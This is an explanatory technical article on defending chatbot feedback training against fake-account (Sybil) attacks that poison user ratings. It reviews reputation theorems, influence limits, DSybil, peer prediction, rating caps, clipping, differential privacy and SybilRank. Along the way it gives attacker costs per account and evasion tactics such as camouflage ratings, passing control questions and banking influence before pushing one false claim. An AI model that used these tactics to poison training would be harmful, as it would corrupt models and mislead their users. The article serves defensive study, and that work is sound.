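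An attacker can reduce this uniformity. Westwood removed the refusals with a small change to the prompt, although he kept the original results. In Prolific's study, asking each persona for a range of likely answers instead of a single one cut the error by 35% to 48%. Using different models for different accounts should also help, but it takes more work.

The company whose model drives the accounts may also be able to detect the attack. If someone used OpenAI's API to write messages and pasted them into ChatGPT, OpenAI could in principle match the text, much as a developer can recognize its own model's answers on Arena. An attacker can avoid this by using a competitor's model or one that runs on their own computer, which according to Westwood also brings the cost per response close to zero. None of the companies discussed here has said publicly whether it looks for such matches.

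Automation also makes detection cheaper. A company can run typing checks on every account and respond to a suspicious result by leaving out that account's ratings instead of banning the user. A 2.4% false alarm rate would be hard to accept if each false alarm closed a real customer's account. It matters less if the company only loses 2.4% of its honest ratings, unless the lost ratings come mostly from one kind of user, such as people who paste a lot of text or type with the help of software.

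## Theorems on fake identities and reputation

The costs worked out so far depend on current prices and on the checks that companies use. Computer scientists have also proved results that don't depend on prices. Some show that a system can't keep out every fake account on its own. Others set an upper bound on the harm that fake accounts can do when the system scores each rater on past performance, and show how much honest feedback this protection wastes.

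### Why tests of computing power fail

Douceur (2002) named the attack in *The Sybil Attack* and proved four short lemmas about it. He modeled a network of computers whose only contact is through messages. Some follow the rules, and others do whatever their resources allow. Conditions otherwise favor the defenders, since every message arrives and nobody can jam the network. To check whether two identities belong to different parties, a computer can rely on a trusted agency, its own tests, or the word of identities it has already accepted.

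Without the agency, two parties can prove directly that they are two only by doing something that one could not do alone. Douceur's main example is a puzzle. The tester sends each identity a random number *y*, and the identity has to find *x* and *z* such that

hash(*x* | *y* | *z*) ends in *n* zero bits.

The bars mean that the three numbers are joined end to end. A hash function turns any input into a string of bits that looks random, so the solver can only keep guessing, and each extra zero doubles the expected work. The tester checks the answer in one step.

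The puzzle has to be easy enough for the honest user with the weakest machine, so an attacker with ρ times that machine's resources can present ⌊ρ⌋ identities (ρ rounded down). If an old phone needs a minute to solve the puzzle, an attacker who rents hardware that guesses 5,000 times as fast can answer for 5,000 accounts in the same minute. A harder puzzle would lock out the old phone without changing the ratio.

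Given enough time, even an attacker with slow hardware can create any number of fake accounts, because a machine that has solved the puzzle for one account can start on the next, unless the system tests all accounts at the same moment. No consumer service could do that, since people sign up whenever they like. A storage test can run continuously, because the tester can keep asking for excerpts of data that each identity has to store, but the data would fill most of every honest user's disk.

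Vouching has similar problems. Suppose a system accepts any identity that *q* accepted identities vouch for. Attackers who get *q* identities accepted can then vouch for as many more as they like. If honest machines run their tests at different times, even one attacker with a minimal machine can gain extra identities by presenting a different one to each group of *q* machines. With 1,000 honest machines and *q* = 50, the attacker can get 20 identities accepted.

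Douceur concluded that a system without a trusted agency is safe only if everyone has nearly equal resources, all tests happen at once, and the required number of vouchers exceeds the number of attackers. He considered these conditions unrealistic for any large system. Later work reduced the computing effort required of honest users. In *Peace Through Superior Puzzling*, honest users spend effort at a rate of order √(*TJ*) + *J*, where *T* is the attacker's spending rate and *J* is the rate at which honest users join. Ignoring constant factors, if an attacker spends 10,000 units while 100 honest users join, the honest users spend about 1,100 units. Puzzles of this kind still don't prevent fake accounts, but only make attackers spend computing effort on them.

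Issuing every account doesn't make a chatbot company the trusted agency that Douceur's network lacks, because the company still can't tell which accounts belong to the same person. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, Douceur offers no way to check that each person gets only one identity, and in practice somebody has to do it by hand or in person. Companies avoid this work by relying on phone carriers and card issuers. Douceur warned that such outside checks can fail when someone else changes them, as when a proposed privacy feature for internet addresses undermined a storage system that identified computers by address. SIM farms exploit the reliance on carriers, which never promised to limit each person to one number.

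### Scores that treat every account alike

A company that can't keep fake accounts out might still give them low scores. In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) studied rules that calculate reputation from a graph in which an arrow from one account to another means that the first trusts the second. They proved that no symmetric rule can withstand fake accounts. Traupman explains that a rule is symmetric if relabeling the accounts leaves the scores unchanged, so that only the pattern of arrows matters.

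A graph of four accounts shows why a symmetric rule is vulnerable to fake accounts. Ana and Carl trust Bea, and nobody trusts Dan, so Bea has a higher score than Dan. Dan then opens three fake accounts, Ana 2, Bea 2 and Carl 2, and has Ana 2 and Carl 2 trust Bea 2. If Ana, Bea and Carl swap names with their copies, the graph stays the same, so a symmetric rule has to give Bea and Bea 2 the same score. Dan now owns an account that ties with Bea, although no honest person trusts it. He could do the same in a larger graph by copying all of it.

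An attacker may not need that many accounts. *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016), a set of lecture slides that follow a chapter by Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011), gives a stronger theorem that no symmetric rule can protect its ranking, even against an attacker who adds only one account. The theorem applies to PageRank, the method on which Google built its search engine, because PageRank is symmetric.

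A rule can get around the theorem by measuring trust from a fixed starting account that the attacker can't copy. One such rule, max-flow, treats each arrow as a pipe with a limited capacity and scores an account by the largest flow that can reach it from the start. Suppose the company's own account trusts Ana with a capacity of 5, and Ana trusts Dan with a capacity of 2. Any flow to Dan's fake accounts must pass through the pipe from Ana to Dan, so none of them can score more than 2.

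Dan can still overtake someone by lowering that person's score. If the company trusts Dan with 2 and Bea with 1, and Dan trusts Bea with 2, Bea scores 3. When Dan withdraws his trust, she drops to 1 and he passes her. Loiseau therefore lists max-flow as protecting scores but not rankings. However, *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) describes it as protecting both. PathRank, which ranks accounts by their shortest path from the starting point, protects both.

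For ratings, a bigger problem is that max-flow limits each fake account separately. A hundred accounts behind Dan could score 2 each, or 200 in total, and Stannat and colleagues point out that this total can grow without limit. A system that counts votes has to calculate the flow to all voters at once, so that Dan's accounts share his 2 units. In *DSybil*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2009) argue that even this shared limit is too weak where few honest people vote. Suppose each user has ten trust links, 1% of users vote on an item, and the attacker controls 0.1% of users. The attacker then has as many links to vote through as there are honest voters.

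Chatbot users don't vouch for one another, so a company has no graph of this kind. But Dan's trick works only because accounts and arrows can be copied freely. An account's age, its payments and its record with the company's own evaluators are harder to copy, because they take the attacker time, money or work. Stannat and colleagues make a related point about an impossibility proof by Seuken and Parkes, which treated an attack as requiring no work even though the attacker had first done real work for an honest user.

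### The influence limiter

Resnick and Sami (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe the influence limiter, a rule they introduced the year before. A recommender system predicts whether a target user will like an item and updates the prediction as ratings arrive. Once the target user rates the item, the system can work out whether each earlier rating made the prediction better or worse. The influence limiter adds up these effects for each rater, then caps the effect of the rater's next rating so that it can do no more harm than the rater's net contribution so far plus a small allowance, *c*/*n*.

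Each rater can therefore do at most *c*/*n* of net harm, so an attacker with *n* fake accounts can do at most *c*. Resnick and Sami call a system with this property (*n*, *c*)-robust. The guarantee holds for any number of honest raters.

In a simplified version, the influence of one fake account rises and falls. Suppose the company wants to limit the harm from 1,000 fake accounts to *c* = 10, so each account starts with an influence of 0.01. Predictions run from 0 to 1 and start at 0.5. The later verdict is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, and the error is the squared difference between prediction and verdict. A thumbs up from an account with influence *R* moves the prediction a fraction *R* of the way toward 1, or all the way if *R* is 1 or more. The fake account upvotes four good answers and then three bad ones.

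| Rating | Later verdict | Prediction after the rating | Change in error | Influence afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | 0.505 | −0.0050 | 0.0150 |
| 2 | Good | 0.507 | −0.0074 | 0.0224 |
| 3 | Good | 0.511 | −0.0111 | 0.0335 |
| 4 | Good | 0.517 | −0.0165 | 0.0499 |
| 5 | Bad | 0.525 | +0.0256 | 0.0243 |
| 6 | Bad | 0.512 | +0.0123 | 0.0120 |
| 7 | Bad | 0.506 | +0.0060 | 0.0060 |

The account reduced the error by about 0.040 and then added about 0.044. The net harm is 0.004, well within its allowance of 0.01.

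Honest raters also start with an influence of 0.01. In this example, one who is always right needs 13 ratings before a thumbs up counts in full. If the company guarded against a million fake accounts instead of a thousand, with the same *c*, the honest rater would need about 30. More generally, Resnick and Sami proved that the limiter discards at most on the order of log(*n*/*c*) information from each honest rater, and that any (*n*, *c*)-robust system has to discard at least that order of information in the worst case.

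The proof of the lower bound uses fake accounts that rate at random. A system can't reliably tell an informed rater from a lucky guesser until it has seen many ratings, so limiting the influence of guessers also limits the influence of informed raters. A recommender that could withstand unlimited fake accounts would therefore have to ignore everyone. Something else, such as a fee or a phone check, has to keep *n* finite.

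A logarithm grows slowly, but most people submit few ratings. The average voter in the Arena data that Huang and colleagues studied cast 3.5 votes. In the example, three correct ratings raise a person's influence to about 0.03, so if a company used this rule, its most frequent raters would have most of the influence.

The guarantee also limits total error, not the error on any particular answer. An attacker who wants a model to repeat one false claim can gain influence by rating homework answers honestly, then use it all on that claim. After 13 correct ratings, one thumbs up would move a prediction to 1. Resnick and Sami chose to allow this so that good raters could gain influence over time. Their measure of harm also counts only the immediate change in a prediction, not the effects on later ones, which are what someone attacking a language model wants. They name those later effects as a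 problem for future work.

### DSybil

Yu and colleagues' system, DSybil, protects one user at a time. It uses other accounts' votes to help that user pick good items from a list, such as the day's news stories. Each account starts with no trust. DSybil recommends an item if the accounts that voted for it have a combined trust above a threshold. If no item qualifies, it picks one at random.

Alice then reports whether the item was good. If a random pick was good, DSybil divides a fixed amount of starting trust among the voters who had none, then doubles the trust of everyone who voted for it. If any pick was bad, DSybil halves the trust of its voters. If a good item was already above the threshold, DSybil leaves trust unchanged, because Alice was getting enough help without more votes. Fake accounts therefore can't gain trust by voting for such items.

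Yu and colleagues proved that the expected number of bad recommendations is of order *D* log *M*, however cleverly the fake accounts vote, and that no algorithm can do better than this order. *M* is the largest number of fake accounts that vote on any one item. *D* is the smallest number of honest users with Alice's tastes who between them voted for a given share *f* of the good items. With the paper's settings, the bound is

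(1 + 2*p*) / (*p* × *f*) × *D* × ⌈log₂(4(*W* + *M*))⌉,

where *p* is the minimum share of good items on each list and *W* is the largest number of honest voters on any item. Suppose *p* and *f* are both 0.5, *D* is 5 and *W* is 1,000. With a million fake voters per item, Alice gets at most 880 bad recommendations on average over her whole time with the system. With 10 billion, she gets at most 1,440.

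The team tested DSybil on a year of votes from Digg, a site where users voted on news stories. About 12% of recommendations were bad when each story had 10 billion fake voters and an average of 1,239 honest ones. For a user who had already used the system for a month when the attack began, about 4% were bad.

DSybil can handle an unlimited number of fake accounts over time, but its bound depends on how many vote on one item. To keep that number finite, Yu and colleagues would require each voting account to solve a one-minute puzzle every week once an item has too many votes. A week has about 10,000 minutes, so a million hijacked computers could maintain at most about 10 billion accounts. Douceur showed that such puzzles can't keep fake accounts out, but here they only have to limit the number.

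DSybil also suits Digg better than it suits a chatbot. On Digg, *D* was small because a few enthusiasts had voted on a large share of the good stories. A chatbot writes each answer for one person, who is usually the only one to rate it, so raters' records seldom overlap. A company could show the same pair of answers to many users or treat similar answers as one item, but either change would also let an attacker's accounts rate those shared items.

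Other recommender research also relies on the user's own experience. Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, showed that for a class of algorithms they call linear, fake data causes a distortion of at most (1/*n*) × ln(1/(1 − *r*)). Here *r* is the fake share of the data and *n* is the number of ratings the target user has given, so the limit falls as that user rates more. Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, designed a protocol that protects groups with incompatible tastes at the same time. Its worst-case loss per user doesn't grow with the number of users.

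### Most chat ratings have no later outcome

The influence limiter and DSybil need a later verdict from someone the system trusts to score a rater. Some chat answers can get one, because a company can test code and check arithmetic. But when someone upvotes a condolence letter or a summary of a dispute, nothing happens later to show whether they were right. A company can't simply use the next user's rating as the verdict, because that user may be another of the attacker's accounts.

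Scoring raters on whether they agree with each other can reward lying even without fake accounts, as an example in Loiseau's slides shows. A product is equally likely to have high or low quality. Buyers have a good experience 85% of the time if quality is high and 45% of the time if it is low. After a bad experience, a buyer should still expect the next buyer to report a good one with 54% probability, so a buyer scored on agreement would lie and report a good experience.

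A method called peer prediction removes this incentive. The system uses each buyer's report to calculate the probability that the next buyer will report a good experience, which is 71% after a good report and 54% after a bad one. The buyer's score is the logarithm of the probability calculated for the next buyer's actual report. If others are honest, a buyer with a bad experience expects a score of −0.69 for telling the truth and −0.76 for lying.

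One person with two accounts can ignore that condition. If the system pairs the two accounts and both always report a good experience, each scores −0.34, while honest buyers average −0.63. Random pairing makes such a match unlikely for an attacker with few accounts, but an attacker with a large share of the accounts would get many such matches.

### Control questions and agreement between raters

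A company can create its own outcomes with control questions, whose right answers it already knows. For example, a chatbot could occasionally show two answers, one plainly false, and record which one the user prefers. This would catch careless scripts and accounts that vote at random. But an attacker can answer every control question correctly and lie only about the product or claim in question. Westwood's survey agent did much the same, passing almost every attention check while its political preferences followed instructions. Control questions also test users only on questions with known answers, and much of what companies want to learn from users is a matter of taste.

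When the correct answers are unknown, the usual method is the one Dawid and Skene published in 1979 to estimate clinicians' error rates without knowing patients' true conditions. It starts by taking the majority answer to each question as correct and estimates each rater's accuracy from how often they match it. It then works out the answers again, giving more weight to accurate raters, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. In the simplest version, with yes-or-no questions, a rater with accuracy *a* gets a weight of ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)).

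The method assumes that raters make their mistakes independently, but fake accounts under one owner don't. If they make up most of the raters and always agree, the method takes their answers as the truth and lowers everyone else's estimated accuracy for disagreeing. They can also win as a minority. Suppose a fake account rates popular answers the way most people do and reaches an estimated accuracy of 95%, while two honest people, who sometimes disagree with the majority, are at 80%. On an obscure question that only these three rate, the fake account's weight of 2.94 exceeds the two honest people's combined weight of 2.77.

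Huang and colleagues' test for abnormal voters had the same weakness, since attackers could pass it by copying the public ranking. Weighting users by agreement can also reward shared bad habits. Meta's users tended to give a thumbs up when saying good night, and a method based on agreement would treat those votes as accurate. It would also give less weight to a pharmacist who was the only user to notice a wrong dose.

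A company could instead have its own staff check a random sample of ratings after users submit them. Unlike control questions, these checks can include the ratings the attacker cares about. If staff check 1% of ratings, they have an 87% chance of seeing at least one of 200 poisoned ratings. But if the attacker spreads the 200 over 20 accounts, staff would expect to see poisoned ratings from only about two of the accounts. They would then have to recognize the lie and look for other ratings that push the same claim.

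## Limits on each user's influence: the mathematics and the experiments

The influence limiter and DSybil rely on learning later whether a rating was right, which never happens for most chat ratings. A company can instead limit how much any single account affects the model, without having to decide who is honest. This keeps one person who rates all day from one account from having an outsized influence. Someone with many accounts can still get around the limit, which only multiplies the number of accounts they need by a factor the company can calculate in advance.

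### Limits on counts, weights and updates

The simplest limit is a per-user cap. If an account casts 200 ratings and the cap is 5, the company discards 195 of them.

A limit on weight keeps all 200 ratings but gives them a fixed total weight. If that total is 1, each rating has a weight of 1/200, and the account has as much influence as one that cast a single rating. The company still learns what the user liked across 200 conversations.

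Neither limit changes how strongly one rating can affect the model. Under the pair loss, a rating that contradicts a 2-point difference in the model's scores has about seven times the effect of one that agrees with it, and poisoned ratings usually contradict what the model has learned. Clipping limits this effect by shrinking any user's update that exceeds a fixed size.

A cap's effect also depends on which ratings the company keeps. If it keeps the first ones or those from the longest conversations, an attacker can make sure the poisoned ratings qualify. A random selection is harder to exploit. Suppose a farmed account casts 100 ratings, 10 poisoned and 90 camouflage, and the company keeps 10. A random selection would include one poisoned rating on average, so the attacker would need ten times as many accounts as one who can predict the selection.

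### How clipping works

Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, describe a training procedure that clips each user's update. It repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random batch of *n* users and a few records from each.
2. For each record, calculate the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how the loss changes with each of the model's parameters. Average the gradients of each user's records to get one update *g* per user.
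3. Measure the length of *g*, written ‖*g*‖, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If it exceeds a bound *C*, shrink the update to length *C* and keep its direction: clipped *g* = *g* / max(1, ‖*g*‖ / *C*).
4. Add up the clipped updates, add random noise in proportion to *C*, and divide by *n*.
5. Change the model's parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

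The averaging in step 2 limits the weight of a user who submits many records, and the clipping in step 3 limits the effect of an extreme update. Suppose a model has two parameters, the clipping bound is 1 and a batch has 1,000 users. A hostile account's update is (30, 40), which has length 50. Clipping scales it down to (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, so the account can move the batch average by at most 0.001 instead of 0.05.

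Twenty hostile accounts in the same batch could move the average by 0.02, because their updates all point the same way. Honest users' updates point in many directions and partly cancel out. On an obscure subject that no honest user in the batch has rated, there may be little to offset the hostile updates.

The noise in step 4 protects privacy, and a company that only wants to limit attackers could leave it out. Clipping limits an account's influence only within each training step, so an account that appears in many batches influences the model again each time. Caps on ratings have the same problem in a service that retrains often. Cursor's training cycle for Composer takes about five hours, so a cap of 10 ratings per cycle would still let one account contribute about 48 ratings a day.

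### Where to set the cap

A low cap on ratings per user removes honest people's ratings, mostly those of the heaviest users, while a high cap lets each fake account have more influence. In an invented example, 990 light users cast 2 ratings each and 10 heavy users cast 200 each. Light users favor short answers in 40% of their ratings, and heavy users do so in 90%. An attacker adds 10 fake accounts that rate as often as the cap allows.

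| Cap per account | Honest ratings kept | Share of those that favor short answers | Fake share of all ratings used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 of 3,980 | 40.5% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 2,000 | 40.5% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 2,180 | 44.6% | 8.4% |
| 200 | 3,980 | 65.1% | 33.4% |

Raising the cap from 2 to 200 changes the apparent preference from long answers to short ones. The lower figure, 40.5%, is correct if the company wants to please the average person, since 99% of its users are light users. If it wants to improve the average conversation, 65.1% is closer, and a cap of 2 would hide what its heaviest users want.

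Amin, Kulesza and colleagues (2019), in *Bounding User Contributions*, analyzed this choice for companies that add noise to protect privacy. In their simplest case, a company wants to publish a total to which user *i* contributes *x*ᵢ. It counts at most *T* from anyone, then adds enough noise to hide any one person's contribution. The expected error is at most

*T* / ε + Σ max(0, *x*ᵢ − *T*),

where Σ means the sum over all users and ε (epsilon) sets the strictness of the privacy guarantee, with smaller values being stricter. The first term is the noise and the second is what the cap cuts off. Raising *T* by one adds 1/ε to the noise and recovers one unit from every user above the cap. The best cap is therefore the contribution of the user who ranks about 1/ε from the top.

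In the example, if the company publishes the total number of honest ratings with ε = 0.5, the error is at most 400 with a cap of 200 and at most 1,984 with a cap of 2. With ε = 0.05, the maximum errors are 4,000 and 2,020, so the lower cap is better. Amin and colleagues also estimated the number of ratings in MovieLens, a dataset of 20 million movie ratings from 138,000 people, and found that no fixed rule, such as capping everyone at the median, worked well for every value of ε.

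The company can use a similar calculation to choose a cap when some accounts are fake. If it expects *A* fake accounts, raising the cap by one admits *A* more poisoned ratings, plus one more honest rating from each honest user above the cap. If a poisoned rating does as much harm as an honest one does good, the company should raise the cap until only *A* honest users remain above it. In the example, the best cap is 200 against nine fake accounts and 2 against eleven. An attacker who wants to plant one false claim probably does more harm per rating than an honest user does good, which favors a lower cap.

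Amin and colleagues found that when a model learns from users who contribute very unequal amounts of data, no cap on individual contributions eliminates both the noise and the bias, even with unlimited data. The bias disappears if heavy and light users have the same tastes, but the researchers note that very active users often behave differently from occasional ones.

Caps also require the company to know which ratings came from the same account. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) points out that an organization must therefore keep identifiers it could otherwise delete, which conflicts with the practice of separating feedback from user IDs.

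### What differential privacy guarantees against a group

User-level differential privacy turns a limit on influence into a mathematical guarantee. Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ only in that one of them also contains all of one user's data. A training procedure *M* satisfies the guarantee if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible trained models,

Pr[*M*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) is in *S*] + δ.

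The set *S* could be all the models that repeat a certain false claim. The term δ allows for a small probability that the guarantee fails. When δ is zero, one account can raise the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, which is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1.

Adding *k* accounts one at a time applies this factor *k* times, so together they can raise the probability by a factor of up to e^(*k*ε). The table uses ε = 0.1 and assumes that training on honest feedback alone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a model that repeats the claim. Each account costs $0.26, the average price of an American phone verification.

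| Fake accounts | Price | Largest possible factor | Highest possible chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.26 | 1.1 | 0.11% |
| 20 | $5.20 | 7.4 | 0.74% |
| 50 | $13.00 | 148 | 14.8% |
| 100 | $26.00 | 22,026 | 100% |

With 100 accounts, the guarantee no longer rules anything out. The failure term δ also grows by a factor of (e^(*k*ε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1) with *k* accounts. If δ is 0.00001 for one account, it is about 0.0006 for 20 accounts and exceeds 1 for 100. These figures are upper limits on an attack's effect, and a real attack may achieve far less.

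Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, applied this reasoning to poisoning. They measure the average distance between the trained model and what the attacker wants. When δ is 0, an attacker must change at least (1/ε) ln τ training items, rounded up, to divide that distance by τ. With ε = 0.1, cutting the distance in half takes at least 7 items and cutting it to a tenth takes at least 24. The bound is on items, so it applies to accounts only if the privacy guarantee covers everything a user contributes. If the guarantee covers single ratings, an account with 50 ratings counts as 50 items.

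They also attacked small private models to see how close an attacker could get to this limit. In a test with 317 data points, changing 10 had little effect, but attacks grew stronger as the number of changed points rose toward 100. With medical data on 310 patients and ε = 0.1, the attack pushed the model toward classifying a small group of patients with abnormal vertebrae as normal. With ε = 1, changing 100 of 1,598 wine samples made the model rate a poor wine much higher.

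The attacks always fell short of the theoretical limit, so privacy may protect better in practice than the theorem guarantees. The attacker also knew the entire training set, which no chatbot user does. But the models were simple classifiers and regressions, so the results don't show how a language model would respond.

### What a cap adds to the price

Hillel and colleagues' result can be read as 100 or 1,000 poisoned ratings. For each reading, the table gives the number of accounts needed and their total price at $0.26 per account, excluding labor.

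| Cap per account | 100 poisoned ratings | 1,000 poisoned ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 account, $0.26 | 1 account, $0.26 |
| 10 | 10 accounts, $2.60 | 100 accounts, $26 |
| 5 | 20 accounts, $5.20 | 200 accounts, $52 |
| 1 | 100 accounts, $26 | 1,000 accounts, $260 |

A cap of 5 ratings stops an attacker with one account, since 5 ratings are far below either budget. An attacker willing to buy accounts can still succeed by paying more, and the total price is at most $260 even under the strictest cap. In the example with heavy and light users, the strictest cap would also discard three quarters of the honest ratings.

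A cap becomes useful against this attacker when accounts are expensive. If each account needed a $20 monthly subscription, 1,000 poisoned ratings under a cap of 5 per account would require 200 accounts and cost $4,000 for one month. Without the cap, the same attack would cost $20.

### What the limits cost in quality

To measure how much user-level privacy worsens a model's predictions, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on emails from the Enron corporation, treating each sender as one user. The senders contributed very unequally, with a median of 2 emails, an average of 13.2 and a maximum of 5,049. The table shows perplexity on held-out emails, where lower is better.

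| Emails used and noise added | Fixed selection from each sender | New selection at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per sender, no noise | 19.53 | 18.64 |
| 2 per sender, no noise | 23.00 | 22.87 |
| 10 per sender, ε = 8 | 28.51 | 29.87 |
| 10 per sender, ε = 1 | 35.23 | 34.01 |

Only the fixed selection is a true cap, because a new selection at every step can eventually use all of a sender's emails. Tightening the cap from 10 emails to 2 raised perplexity by about 3.5 points, while adding noise for ε = 8 raised it by about 9. A company that wants to limit attackers and doesn't need a privacy guarantee can therefore avoid most of the increase. The increase also depends on the data. On book summaries, where the researchers treated each book as a user, a cap of 10 with ε = 8 raised perplexity only from 25.62 to 27.00.

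These values of ε formally guarantee little protection against poisoning, even though the noise greatly reduces quality. At ε = 8, a single account could multiply the probability of an outcome by up to 2,981 without violating the guarantee.

*Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment closer to user feedback. The researchers protected the preference labels of 1,800 simulated users with 50 ratings each, trained a reward model on them, and used it to tune models that summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 then compared the summaries with those of the same model before preference tuning. With Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, the tuned version won 63% of comparisons at ε = 8. At the stricter setting of ε = 3 it won only 39%, so the model did better without the ratings.

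They also analyzed an older method that randomly flips some ratings to hide what each user chose. To protect 50 ratings with a total ε of 8, each label could be correct only 54% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Their own method averages each user's gradients and compares the result with the other users' in the batch. It drops a user if fewer than half of the batch's updates are close to theirs, keeps the user if at least two thirds are close, and decides at random in between.

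Zhang, Lei and colleagues designed this step to reduce noise, but it could also remove a few hostile accounts. It could remove honest people with unusual tastes too, and fake accounts that made up most of a batch would look normal. Chua and colleagues are more skeptical of the underlying technique, because they found that on emails and book summaries, users' updates would have to be about ten times closer together before it reduced the noise. Zhang, Lei and colleagues got less noise with it on ratings of summaries, so the benefit seems to depend on how much users agree.

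Larger experiments have been more encouraging. *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, Google, 2025) describes fine-tuning a 350-million-parameter model on StackOverflow posts and news articles. The private models did better than the model before fine-tuning. The Google team had also shown that earlier methods of converting a guarantee about single examples into one about users added orders of magnitude more noise than necessary.

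For the version of training that samples individual examples, the team found that capping each user's examples at the median number per user worked well. Amin and colleagues had found that a median cap can be a poor choice for estimating a sum, but finding the best cap would require training a large model many times, which a company can't afford.

None of these fine-tuning experiments included an attacker, so they show how much the limits reduce model performance but not how many poisoned ratings the limits stop. A direct test would repeat Hillel and colleagues' experiment with the poisoned ratings spread over different numbers of accounts, and compare caps, weights and clipping.

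### Limits on phones in Google's keyboard

Google has used clipping and participation limits in training the small language models that suggest the next word in Gboard, its keyboard app. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how each participating phone trains a copy of the model on its own text, clips the resulting change and sends it to Google's server. The server combines changes from at least 6,500 phones per round and adds noise.

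For British English, Xu and colleagues set the clipping bound at 5, so one phone in a round of 6,500 can move the average by at most 5/6,500, or about 0.0008. The noise had a standard deviation seven times the bound, so about seven phones pushing in the same direction, each as far as the bound allows, would match one standard deviation of a round's noise.

Training also limits how many times a phone can take part across rounds and sets a minimum number of rounds between its contributions. A timer on the phone makes it wait at least 24 hours between contributions. For Spanish in Spain, this kept contributions at least 313 rounds apart, so a phone could take part at most 10 times in 3,000 rounds. Smaller groups of users allow less spacing. With a million phones and 6,500 per round, the gap can't exceed about 153 rounds.

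These limits would close the gap that a cap per training cycle leaves open, but they apply per phone, not per person, so someone with 100 phones gets 100 times the influence. An attacker might also get around a timer that runs on the phone by modifying the software. For two of the models, Google used a cryptographic method that lets the server see only the combined update. This protects people's text but prevents the company from identifying suspicious phones by their updates.

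More recent work has reduced the loss of quality. *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (2024) introduced a way of adding noise that works with a wide range of gaps between a phone's contributions. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) describes an English model that Google trained with a new system and tested on some Gboard users. Its privacy budget was about a third of the previous production model's, yet people typed as fast and changed as many suggestions as before. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

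That budget is 0.215 on a scale called zCDP, which corresponds to an ε of roughly 3.4 if δ is 0.00001. One phone could then raise the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to about 29. The budget grows with the square of the number of colluding phones, so it is 100 times larger for ten phones. The small size of each clipped update probably protects Gboard from a handful of hostile phones more than this formal guarantee does.

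### Training on separate groups and taking a vote

A company could split its users at random into groups, train a separate reward model on each group's ratings, and let the models vote on which of two answers is better. Researchers call this partition aggregation. Each account belongs to one group, so it can affect only one model's vote, however many ratings it submits.

Suppose there are 101 groups, and without an attack 91 models would prefer the true answer and 10 the false one. If an attacker changes the votes of 40 of those 91, the true answer still wins by 51 votes to 50. The company can therefore certify that no set of 40 fake accounts could change this result. In general, the certified number is the largest whole number below half the difference between the two vote counts.

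The certificate makes the pessimistic assumption that one account can corrupt a whole group's model. If so, 41 accounts might be enough, at a cost of about $11. If each account's ratings are capped, an attacker would probably need many accounts in each group. Suppose it takes 100 poisoned ratings to corrupt a model, whatever the size of its group, and the cap is 5 ratings per account. The attacker would then need 20 accounts against a single model, but 20 in each of 41 groups against the grouped models. Accounts are assigned at random across all 101 groups, so this takes roughly 1,900 accounts, which cost about $490.

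This gain depends on whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed number of ratings or a fixed share of them, which is an open question. If it is a fixed share, poisoning each group's smaller dataset takes proportionally fewer ratings, so splitting the users into groups adds almost nothing to the total the attacker needs.

Voting also lowers quality, because each model learns from about 1% of the ratings. That may be enough for common questions, but on an obscure one most groups would have no relevant ratings. The models might then split 55 to 46, and the result would be guaranteed against only four fake accounts. The guarantee is therefore weakest on topics such as little-known companies and rare diseases, where an attacker would also meet the least opposition from honest users.

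## Detection studies: finding fake accounts from links and behavior

Caps and clipping treat every account alike, so an attacker can overcome them by buying more accounts. A company can also try to detect the fake accounts and discard their ratings. If it catches 95% of them in time, the attacker has to buy 20 times as many for the same effect.

The best-documented methods come from social networks between 2010 and 2014. Simple scripts ran most fake accounts then, and a language model can now imitate some of the human behavior that those scripts got wrong. Other signals, such as shared machines and payment cards, don't depend on how convincing an account's messages are.

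### Following friendships from trusted accounts

Someone with a thousand fake accounts can make them all friends with each other, but a friendship with a real person needs that person's consent. Real and fake accounts should therefore form two regions of the network with few links between them. A short random walk that starts at a real account and moves from friend to friend will rarely reach the fake region.

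Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012), in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, built a system called SybilRank on this idea. It works in four steps:

1. Staff inspect a few accounts in each community of the network and pick some that are clearly real. These "seeds" share a fixed amount of trust.
2. Every account divides its trust equally among its friends and adds up what it receives from them. This repeats for a number of rounds proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the number of accounts.
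3. The system divides each account's trust by its number of friends, because popular accounts collect more, and sorts the accounts by the result.
4. Staff check random samples from each part of the list, starting at the bottom, to estimate what share is fake.

The paper's small example has five real accounts and four fake ones, with a single friendship linking the two groups. Two of the real accounts, the seeds, start with 324 units of trust each. After four rounds, the real accounts hold 550 units in total and the fake ones 98. Each real account then has 30 to 48 units per friend, and each fake one has 5 to 18. After more than 50 rounds, every account would have 27 units per friend and the ranking would be useless, so the process has to stop early. Cheng and Friedman's impossibility theorem doesn't apply to SybilRank because an attacker can't copy the seeds.

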